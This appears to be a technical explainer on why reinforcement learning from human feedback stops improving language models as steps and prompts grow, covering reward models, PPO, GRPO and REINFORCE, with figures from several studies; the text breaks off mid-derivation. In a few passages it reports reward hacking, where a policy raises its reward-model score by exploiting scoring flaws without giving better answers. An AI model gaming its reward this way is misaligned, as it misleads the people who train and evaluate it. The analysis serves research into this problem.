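# Why gains from reinforcement learning from human feedback level off early as training steps and prompts grow

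## What RLHF trains, and what can be scaled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then trains on a large set of questions, while the second model scores each answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT. The developers of ChatGPT, Llama and Claude have used it since.

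RLHF comes late in a model's development. The phase before it, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next piece of ordinary text, and more data and computation there bring fairly predictable gains. Two studies suggest that RLHF does not benefit from extra resources in the same way. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI) and *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, from ByteDance) both found that test results climbed quickly, then flattened or fell as training continued. RLHF involves several models, each with its own data, so "more data" in such a finding could refer to the data for any of them.

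### From demonstrations to a reward model

Developers first train a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are prompts with answers that people wrote. The result is the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Demonstrations are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), adds that many desirable qualities, such as tone or politeness, have no single correct answer to imitate. A person who could not write an ideal reply can often still tell which of two replies is better.

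The next stage collects such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. A reward model then learns to assign each answer a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it gives the probability of the observed choice as

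$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model scores one answer two points above another, the formula predicts that people will choose the higher one 88% of the time. The loss on that pair is 0.13 if they do and 2.13 if they don't, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning outside the reward model that produced it. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

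A reward model can learn from correctness labels as well as preferences. Hou and colleagues trained one model with a classification loss on correctness labels for mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, and with the Bradley-Terry loss on preferences for general conversation.

In a test on InstructGPT data, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, so the reward models matched labelers' choices almost as often as labelers matched each other's. This was true at least for the answers in the dataset, most of which came from supervised models, but policy training soon produces different kinds of answers.

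### What the policy maximizes

The third stage trains the language model itself, now called the policy, which begins as a copy of the SFT model. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. An answer that the current policy produces for this purpose is a rollout. The objective is

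$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. To compute it, we divide the policy's probability for each answer by the SFT model's, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the SFT model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

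Liu and colleagues also give the exact solution of this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy reweights the SFT model's probabilities toward high-reward answers. With InstructGPT's $\beta = 0.02$, a reward lead of only 0.1 multiplies one answer's odds against another by $e^{5}$, or about 150. The penalty is therefore weak wherever the reward model's scores clearly differ.

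The formula also implies that some levelling off is built into the method. With a fixed reward model and a fixed $\beta$, there is one best policy, and longer training can only approach it. It is less clear why benchmark gains in the Tsinghua-Zhipu runs faded while the reward was still rising.

### How PPO and GRPO compute an update

A raw reward alone does not determine whether training should make an answer more or less likely. An answer that scores 0.9 should become more likely if the policy usually scores 0.4 on that prompt, and less likely if it usually scores 1.2. Both algorithms discussed here therefore use an advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the expected reward. They differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

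Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which became the standard algorithm of early large-scale RLHF. PPO trains an additional network, the value model $V$, to predict at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. It computes the surprise at each token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

and adds up the surprises from that token to the end of the answer, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per token. In RLHF the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both equal 1, and leaving the KL penalty aside, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage at a token is the final reward minus the value model's prediction there. An answer that ends with 0.9 after a prediction of 0.4 gives that token an advantage of 0.5.

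PPO then limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

with $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further adds nothing. Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scored 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, and the version without any limit averaged −0.39, which is worse than no training.

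The value model is costly, often as large as the policy, and hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, introduced an alternative called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It drops the value model, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and grades each answer against the rest of the group:

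$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage. Four answers with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four answers with rewards 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. A tiny difference between near-identical answers, which may be only noise in the reward model, therefore pushes the policy as hard as a large one. If all the answers score the same, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt in that round.

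GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO computes its baseline only from the group of answers to the same prompt, so it needs several answers per prompt. Practitioners often use far more than with PPO, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The two algorithms differ less in practice than on paper. For example, Hou and colleagues normalized rewards within each prompt's group as a general part of their policy training, then ran both PPO and GRPO.

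### Four things that "more" can mean

A developer can scale up RLHF by taking more gradient steps, gathering more distinct prompts, sampling more responses to each prompt, or collecting more labels for the reward model. The InstructGPT and Tsinghua-Zhipu runs used very different amounts of each.

| Quantity | What more of it adds | Ouyang and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Further updates of the policy | About 4,000 | About 1,560 per pass over the prompts |
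| Distinct prompts | New questions for the policy to practise on | About 31,000 | More than 200,000 |
| Responses per prompt, each time the prompt comes up | More answers to compare on one question | 1 | 1 to 16 |
| Reward-model labels | New information about which answers are good | Rankings on 33,000 prompts | In a separate test, 5 to 40 solutions to each of up to 11,000 math questions |

Only the last row adds new information about quality from outside. Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy on prompts "without any human labels", since the reward model does all the scoring. This makes prompts easy to add, and Shen and colleagues were able to add five million to an original one million, mostly from open-source collections. But the same reward model scores the new prompts, so its errors can recur on them.

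A verifier, a program that checks an answer directly, still needs something to check against, such as unit tests or a known solution. Shen and colleagues collected reference answers for their reasoning prompts. For other prompts, they used a reward model to pick the best of several SFT answers as the reference, so nobody had to label those prompts.

### Converting steps into prompts

Training curves often have steps on the horizontal axis, while claims about data are stated in prompts. The settings in Hou and colleagues allow a conversion between the two. Their policy generated $M$ responses to each of 1,024 prompts per round, and the algorithm took one gradient step per $128 \times M$ responses, or 128 prompts' worth. (Their text describes rollouts of "$1024 \times M$ prompts", but they also enlarge the batch in proportion to $M$ to keep the number of steps constant, which is consistent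 with $M$ responses to each of 1,024 prompts.) Each round therefore has 1,024 / 128 = 8 steps. One pass over 200,000 prompts takes 200,000 / 1,024, or about 195 rounds, and so about 1,560 steps. Going from one response per prompt to sixteen multiplies the generated text by sixteen without changing the number of steps.

The calculation assumes that training uses each rollout once, and Hou and colleagues do not state whether theirs did. PPO was designed to allow reuse, and Schulman and colleagues ran several epochs (passes) over each batch of samples before collecting new ones. With four epochs per round, the same 200,000 prompts would take about 6,250 steps, and a curve that bends at step 500 would have bent after 16,000 prompts instead of 64,000.

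InstructGPT's settings are unambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 rollouts in batches of 512, splitting each batch into eight minibatches and using it for one epoch, which gives 500 rounds and 4,000 steps. The run had about 31,000 distinct prompts and used each roughly eight times. It took more than twice as many steps as one pass in the Tsinghua-Zhipu setup, with less than a sixth as many distinct prompts.

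Other reports are harder to convert. *DeepSeekMath* gives about 144,000 questions, 64 responses per question, one update per round and a "training batch size" of 1,024, with no unit. If the batch is 1,024 responses, each step covers 16 questions and a full pass takes 9,000 steps. If it is 1,024 questions, a full pass takes about 140 steps.

The size of a prompt pool can also overstate how many prompts the policy saw. At 128 prompts per step, one pass over ByteDance's combined six million prompts would take nearly 47,000 steps, and a run of 4,000 steps would use about 512,000 of them, under a tenth. ByteDance's batches may well have been larger than Zhipu's, so these figures are only illustrative. But if a run ends long before it exhausts its pool, enlarging the pool changes the mix of prompts and hardly changes the amount of training.

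### What counts as improvement

Four yardsticks appear in this literature, and they can move in opposite directions.

Training reward is the reward model's average score on the policy's own rollouts. It is already computed at every step, and it can be used to check whether the optimizer is working, but not whether answers are getting better, because the policy is trained to raise that same score. Its level also can't be compared across reward models.

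Hou and colleagues relied mainly on benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions with verifiable answers that a model gets right. Their test sets included MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Accuracy does not depend on the reward model's scores, but it covers only part of what people use assistants for. Ouyang and colleagues labeled about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers as classification or question answering, and about 57% as open-ended writing or brainstorming.

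Human preference is used to measure the rest. Ouyang and colleagues' main metric was how often labelers preferred a model's answer to a baseline's, on prompts from customers not represented in the training data. Collecting these preferences is slow and expensive, and the results are noisy because two labelers disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs. Many evaluations therefore use a judge, a language model or reward model that picks the better of two answers, and report the evaluated model's win rate. A judge is quick and consistent, but it may share the reward model's biases, such as favoring long answers, which would make it a poor check on the training reward.

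Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But RLHF also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, until the team mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the policy training. A reported gain or plateau therefore applies to the measure used and may not hold for others.

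Hou and colleagues add a reference point that requires no policy training. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model or another fixed model writes N answers, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. If the selected answers are good, the reward model can identify good answers that the fixed model already produces occasionally. If a trained policy falls well short of that level, the cause lies at least partly in the policy training.

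## The studies that reported the plateau

Two studies reported the plateau. Hou and colleagues tested policies at points during training, while Shen and colleagues trained one policy on a million prompts and another on a pool several times larger. Neither design isolates the effect of the prompts themselves.

### A run on more than 200,000 prompts

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model from Zhipu, then ran PPO on more than 200,000 prompts and tested intermediate versions of the policy on four benchmarks. About 40% of their data was general conversation, 30% mathematics and 30% programming. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant. Many recipes reduce it toward the end of a run, which tends to flatten the learning curve even if the policy could still improve.

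The training reward rose steadily, but the policy's performance on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly early in training and then very little. Hou and colleagues concluded that adding prompts does not significantly improve the policy, and they recommend training it on a moderate number of high-quality prompts. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, because its results kept improving almost linearly with the number of distinct questions.

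Reward rose while accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that the policy was learning to score higher on the reward model without giving better answers. Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model. Their measurements are also consistent with more benign explanations. The training reward is an average over all prompts, including the conversational ones. If the conversational answers gain 0.5 in reward and the others gain nothing, the average still rises by 0.2, but MATH and LiveCodeBench scores would not change.

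The testing method also matters. Hou and colleagues evaluated the policy with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, whereas during training the policy samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. If training raises the share of sampled answers that solve a problem from 60% to 90%, the reward goes up, because the reward model generally scores correct answers higher. But the greedy answer was probably right both times, so the benchmark score does not improve. Accuracy on sampled answers would have shown how much of the rising reward came from solving the same problems more consistently, but Hou and colleagues report only greedy results for their policies.

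Their accuracy curves also average several runs, with reward models of different sizes and different numbers of responses per prompt. Averaging reduces noise, but it can hide turning points. If half the runs gained a point of accuracy late in training and the other half lost one, the mean would stay flat even though every run had changed.

### PPO and GRPO end in the same place

Hou and colleagues ran both PPO and GRPO, which helps because a plateau could come from a weakness in one algorithm. They tested each with a 9-billion and a 32-billion-parameter reward model, and with 4 or 16 responses per prompt. The table gives the final accuracy in percent. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

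| Algorithm | Reward model | Responses | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model only | – | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| GRPO | 9B | 4 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| PPO | 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 32B | 4 | 52.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
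| PPO | 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 9B | 16 | 52.6 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| PPO | 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 32B | 16 | 52.7 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 53.9 |

All eight trained models averaged between 52.0 and 53.9, above the SFT model's 50.7. Replacing PPO with GRPO changed the average by at most 0.3 points, while replacing the 9B reward model with the 32B one added 0.6 to 1.6 points, so the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

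The averages understate RLHF's gains on reasoning because they include MMLU, which depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. PPO left the MMLU score below the SFT model's in all four settings. On MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench alone, the SFT model averages 32.3 and the best run 37.1. This gain of nearly five points is substantial, but it came early and then stopped growing.

The two algorithms reached similar scores, but GRPO moved the policy further from the SFT model and lengthened its answers more, while PPO raised the reward more steadily. To stabilize GRPO, Hou and colleagues multiplied negative normalized rewards by a constant below 1, which makes poor answers affect the policy less than good ones do. With a constant of 0.5, for example, an answer one standard deviation below its group's mean counts as −0.5, while one equally far above the mean still counts as +1.

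GRPO has no value model and still reached the same level, so a badly trained value model is an unlikely cause of the plateau. Other parts of the training setup could still be the cause, because the two algorithms shared them. Both trained on the same prompts with the same reward models, clipped their updates, and used rewards normalized within each prompt's group of answers. A limit in any of these would hold both back equally.

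Hou and colleagues also varied the size of the policy. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on the same three reasoning benchmarks shrank from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 points for a policy of about 200 billion parameters. They took this as a sign that larger models benefit less from RLHF. A 200B model presumably starts with higher scores, so it has fewer easy problems left to learn to solve. It is also about six times the size of the reward model. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

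### Steps and prompts rise together

Showing that more prompts do not help requires comparing policies trained on different numbers of prompts, with everything else the same. The curves in Hou and colleagues do not provide this comparison. In a single pass through the 200,000 prompts, at 128 new prompts per step, the policy would have seen about 51,000 after 400 steps and all of them after about 1,560. Steps and prompts differ by the same factor between any two points on such a curve, so it cannot separate their effects.

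Two further runs would have separated the quantities:

| | 400 steps | 1,560 steps |
|---|---|---|
| About 51,000 distinct prompts | An early point on the curve | Four passes over the same prompts |
| 200,000 distinct prompts | 500 prompts in every step | The end of the curve |

Hou and colleagues do not report two runs that could help explain the plateau. The first would make four passes over 51,000 prompts. If the resulting policy matched the full run, the other 149,000 prompts were unnecessary. If it did worse, fresh prompts were helping, and the flat curve would mean that something else was offsetting their benefit. The second would use 500 prompts per step to test whether the policy needs many updates or only many examples.

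The policy moves further from the SFT model as the steps and prompts increase. Each update moves the policy a little further from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, so a prompt used at step 1,500 trains a different policy than it would have at step 100, and the reward model may score that policy's answers less reliably. The curves therefore show only that accuracy soon stops improving much when this recipe continues on fresh prompts.

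### ByteDance's first run

Shen and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained a baseline policy with PPO on a million prompts from public sources and human annotators. For their "initial run", they added millions of new prompts, mainly in mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. They compared the two policies on their own test set, which covers eight abilities.

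| Ability | Original prompts | With new prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 26.4 | 27.1 | +0.7 |
| Instruction following | 35.1 | 34.8 | −0.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 48.8 | 49.3 | +0.5 |
| Coding | 50.9 | 51.6 | +0.7 |
| Language-processing tasks | 24.8 | 24.7 | −0.1 |
| Knowledge | 36.1 | 37.0 | +0.9 |
| Understanding of context | 40.6 | 40.0 | −0.6 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of task | 40.5 | 39.0 | −1.5 |
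| Overall | 37.7 | 37.7 | 0.0 |

The overall score was 37.7 both with and without the new prompts. This was the score of the smaller of the study's two models, which has about 25 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues do not state the model's size for the initial run, but the larger model, with about 150 billion, scored 49.7 on the same test. Small gains in reasoning, coding and knowledge offset small losses elsewhere. These changes could be a faint effect of the new mix of prompts or noise. Instruction following, which the new prompts also covered, did not improve.

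The scores come from selected checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy. For the baseline, Shen and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 4,000 and kept the one that scored best on this test set. If they did the same for the initial run, each 37.7 is the highest of about forty noisy scores, which tends to be above the true level. That bias would affect both runs, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either score alone.

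Their results tables have no row for the SFT model, so it isn't possible to work out how much RLHF gained on this test before it stalled. As a rough indication, they report elsewhere that their RLHF performed only about as well as sampling five answers from the SFT model and using the reward model to choose one.

Test scores in the initial run rose until about step 3,500 and then gradually declined. Shen and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the scoring, and to a loss of variety among its answers. They describe mathematics inconsistently, listing it in one passage among the abilities that rose and then fell, but reporting in another that mathematics and coding scores improved steadily throughout the same run. Their later comparison of reward types falls between these two accounts, since tasks checked by a program kept improving while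 tasks graded against a reference answer stopped improving near step 2,800.

In a later comparison, the baseline, which used only the original million prompts, also reached a plateau, levelling off at about step 2,000 and staying flat until step 4,000. The larger pool did not remove the plateau, and it is hard to tell whether the extra prompts delayed it.

Shen and colleagues at ByteDance saw a decline, which is a stronger result than the flattening that Hou and colleagues at Zhipu saw. Part of the difference may be due to when each team stopped training. A single pass over 200,000 prompts in the Zhipu setup ends near step 1,560, less than halfway to ByteDance's peak. However, steps in the two studies may involve very different amounts of data, so this is only a possibility.

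### How much of the pool 4,000 steps can cover

In their main text, Shen and colleagues count five million new prompts, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives six million, and an appendix describes about six million prompts from open-source resources. The simplest explanation is that six million is the total and the caption counts the original prompts twice, but the appendix wording does not quite fit that. The calculations below use a total of six million, and a total of seven million would change them by only a sixth.

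The more important missing number is the batch size, which Shen and colleagues do not give. To go once through a million prompts in 4,000 steps, a run must take

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4{,}000} = 250 \text{ prompts per step},$$

and to go once through six million it must take

$$\frac{6{,}000{,}000}{4{,}000} = 1{,}500 \text{ prompts per step}.$$

The table extends this to other batch sizes. The first is the number of prompts Zhipu used per step, and 512 is the batch size OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

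| Prompts per step | Prompts drawn in 4,000 steps | Passes over 1 million | Share of 6 million drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512,000 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 17% |
| 512 | 2,048,000 | 2 | 34% |
| 1,024 | 4,096,000 | 4 | 68% |
| 1,500 | 6,000,000 | 6 | 100% |

If "step" in this study means a round of rollouts with several gradient updates, the same figures apply to prompts per round.

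At 250 prompts per step or fewer, neither run finishes its pool, so both policies see the same number of distinct prompts. Equal scores would then mean that the new prompts were, on average, about as useful as the old ones, but wouldn't show whether training on more distinct prompts helps.

At 1,500 prompts per step, the baseline would have gone through its million prompts six times, while the initial run would have seen six million prompts once each. Equal scores would then be evidence that adding prompts beyond the first million helps no more than repeating those million. At batch sizes between these two, only the baseline repeats prompts, so equal scores are stronger evidence against the value of extra prompts when the batch is larger.

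If Shen and colleagues drew prompts evenly from the combined pool, five out of every six in each batch were new, whatever the batch size. At 250 prompts per step, the policy would have trained on only about 167,000 of the original prompts, while the baseline trained on all million. If the original prompts were better, perhaps because annotators had written some of them, diluting them could have cancelled any benefit from greater variety. Shen and colleagues later gained 1.1 points by keeping only a small selected share of the new prompts and training on mathematics and coding first, which at least shows that the composition of the pool mattered.

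A cleaner test would draw pools of one million and six million prompts at random from the same combined collection, to keep the mix constant, and train on both with a batch large enough to use every prompt in the larger pool.

### Large gains from a small pool at NVIDIA

Work at NVIDIA from the same period gives some indication of whether other teams met the same limits. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a learned reward model with far fewer prompts. They began with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and used the prompts from their own preference dataset. That dataset has 7,118 preference pairs after filtering, and the filtering rates imply about ten thousand before it, so the pool of prompts was at most a twentieth of Zhipu's.

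They compared PPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that raises or lowers the probability of an answer in proportion to its advantage. All three tests in the table use GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Policy | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena Hard | Mean answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| After PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
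| After REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

A pool of this size was enough to gain 29 points on Arena Hard. That agrees with the early part of the Zhipu and ByteDance curves, where most of the improvement came before the policy had seen much of a large pool. Wang and colleagues disagree sharply with Hou and colleagues on the choice of algorithm. REINFORCE beat PPO by 26 points on Arena Hard, while PPO's lead over the starting model was within the confidence intervals.

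Their version of REINFORCE samples four answers to each prompt and grades each one against the mean of the other three:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

Four answers with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −0.40, −0.13, 0.13 and 0.40. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give advantages between −0.02 and 0.02, so near-ties barely move the policy. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would give both groups the same advantages. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO did worse because its value model is biased and unstable, unlike a baseline computed from the other answers.

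If that is right, the gap at Zhipu may be small because normalizing rewards within each group gave PPO much of the benefit of a group baseline and left less room for errors from the value model. The tests also differ. Zhipu's benchmarks have checkable answers, while NVIDIA's scores come from a judge, which may have favored REINFORCE's answers because they were 27% longer. But REINFORCE still gained almost 20 points on the AlpacaEval score, which corrects for length. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4-Turbo may not be strong enough to grade answers at this level.

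The NVIDIA scores do not locate a plateau, because they belong to single checkpoints that Wang and colleagues chose by MT Bench result. Their PPO recipe does suggest that a single run had stopped paying off. They trained in two rounds. The best checkpoint of the first round became both the starting policy and the reference model for the second, so the KL penalty in the second round measured distance from the improved policy. The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows what this does. If each round reached its optimum, the result would be

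$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta_1}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta_2} = \pi_0\, e^{\,r\left(1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2\right)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Wang and colleagues list penalties of 0.005 and 0.01 for PPO, apparently one per round. Together these act like a single penalty of 1/300, or about 0.0033, which is weaker than either. Restarting from a new reference therefore lets the policy go further than one round would allow, however long that round lasted.

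This could explain why a second round helps, though the learning rate also appears to have dropped tenfold between rounds, and the value model was reinitialized from the reward model. It cannot explain the plateau at Zhipu, where reward kept rising after accuracy had flattened. If the KL penalty had stopped the policy from changing, reward would have stopped rising too.

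## How to tell a real plateau from a slow or noisy curve

The curves at Zhipu and ByteDance flattened, but that doesn't prove that training had reached a limit. The policy may still have been improving, too slowly to show on a plot or by too little for the benchmark to measure.

### Slow growth can look like a plateau

Many learning curves follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. For a policy's win rate against a fixed baseline, after training with $n$ preference labels, a power law could take this form:

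$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

With $n = a$ labels, the policy wins half of its comparisons, and $b$ sets how quickly its losses shrink after that. The win rate never stops rising toward 100%. If $a$ is 1,000 and $b$ is 0.2, every tenfold increase in labels multiplies the share of losses by $10^{-0.2}$, or about 0.63.

| Labels | Win rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
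|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.5% | – |
| 20,000 | 72.5% | 16.1 points |
| 200,000 | 82.7% | 10.1 points |
| 2,000,000 | 89.1% | 6.4 points |

Going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels adds 10.1 points, a large gain, but the later part of it is easy to miss on a plot with a linear axis. The first 10,000 extra labels add 2.1 points, while the last 10,000 add only 0.2. The right-hand end of the plot would look like a plateau, although the formula has no limit below 100%.

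Steady improvement can also look like a plateau as training steps increase. Suppose a policy's accuracy rises by one point whenever the number of steps doubles. It gains three points between steps 50 and 400, but just under two in the next 1,160 steps, which would complete a single pass over Zhipu's prompts. This curve has no ceiling, yet it fits Hou and colleagues' description of rapid early improvement followed by marginal gains. Plotting accuracy against the logarithm of steps would help, because steady growth per doubling then appears as a straight line and a true plateau falls below that line.

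Slow growth is still a practical problem. If each doubling of training adds one point, each new point takes as much training as all the previous ones together, so Hou and colleagues could be right to recommend a moderate number of prompts even if their policies had not reached a limit. The decline at ByteDance after step 3,500 is harder to explain as slow growth, because a power law never turns downward.

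### A formula with a ceiling

To estimate a ceiling, we need a formula that contains one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed such a formula after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They trained policies mainly on mathematics problems and used a verifier to check the answers, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect their curves. Their formula is

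$$R(C) - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, $R(C)$ is the share of held-out problems that the policy solves, and $R_0$ is that share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how sharply the curve rises around that point.

For one run with an eight-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues estimated $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. They do not list $R_0$, so the table below assumes 0.25.

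| GPU-hours | Share of the eventual gain | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 39% | 38.9% | – |
| 4,000 | 70% | 50.4% | 11.4 points |
| 8,000 | 90% | 57.4% | 7.0 points |
| 16,000 | 97% | 60.0% | 2.6 points |
| 32,000 | 99% | 60.7% | 0.7 points |

With a smaller $B$, the policy approaches the ceiling more gradually. If $B$ were 1, it would have made only 86% of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours.

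When $C$ is much larger than $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, the formula simplifies to

$$R(C) \approx A - \frac{D}{C^{B}}, \qquad D = (A-R_0)\,C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{B}.$$

This is a power law like the one for win rates, except that we now estimate the ceiling instead of fixing it at 100%. The estimate can depend heavily on which formula we fit. For their longest run, 100,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues fitted a plain power law to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the policy would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave 0.74. The saturating formula gave 0.645 from both starting points, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

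The saturating formula did well partly because the run was so long. According to its fitted values, the policy had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, so there was little further gain to predict when extrapolating to 100,000. Khatri and colleagues also left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly 1,000 steps, out of the fit because the pass rate there climbs almost linearly before it settles onto the curve. If the same rule applied to Zhipu's policies, only about a third of a 1,560-step run would be left to fit. The two setups differ in batch size and task, so their curves may settle at different points.

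### Short runs rarely reveal the ceiling

With data only from 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours, no realistic measurement of the example run could distinguish a ceiling of 61% from no ceiling. A straight line through the pass rates at those two points, with compute on a logarithmic axis, stays within about a quarter of a point of the saturating curve between them. At 8,000 GPU-hours the line predicts 61.8%, which is already above the ceiling, while the curve has reached 57.4%. At 16,000 they are 13 points apart.

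Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, met this problem with small language models trained on chess (their Shen is not the lead author of the ByteDance study). They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct solution. Most of their runs ended while the policy was still improving, and they found the ceiling $A$ "weakly identified", meaning that very different values fitted the data about equally well. They therefore used a log-linear formula:

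$$R(C) = R_{\mathrm{ref}} + S\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen amount of compute $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $S$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. They warn that a good fit is no evidence of unlimited improvement, since a straight line is just what a short piece of the saturating curve looks like.

They also derive how $S$ depends on the position along that curve. If $f$ is the share of the eventual gain that the policy has already made, then

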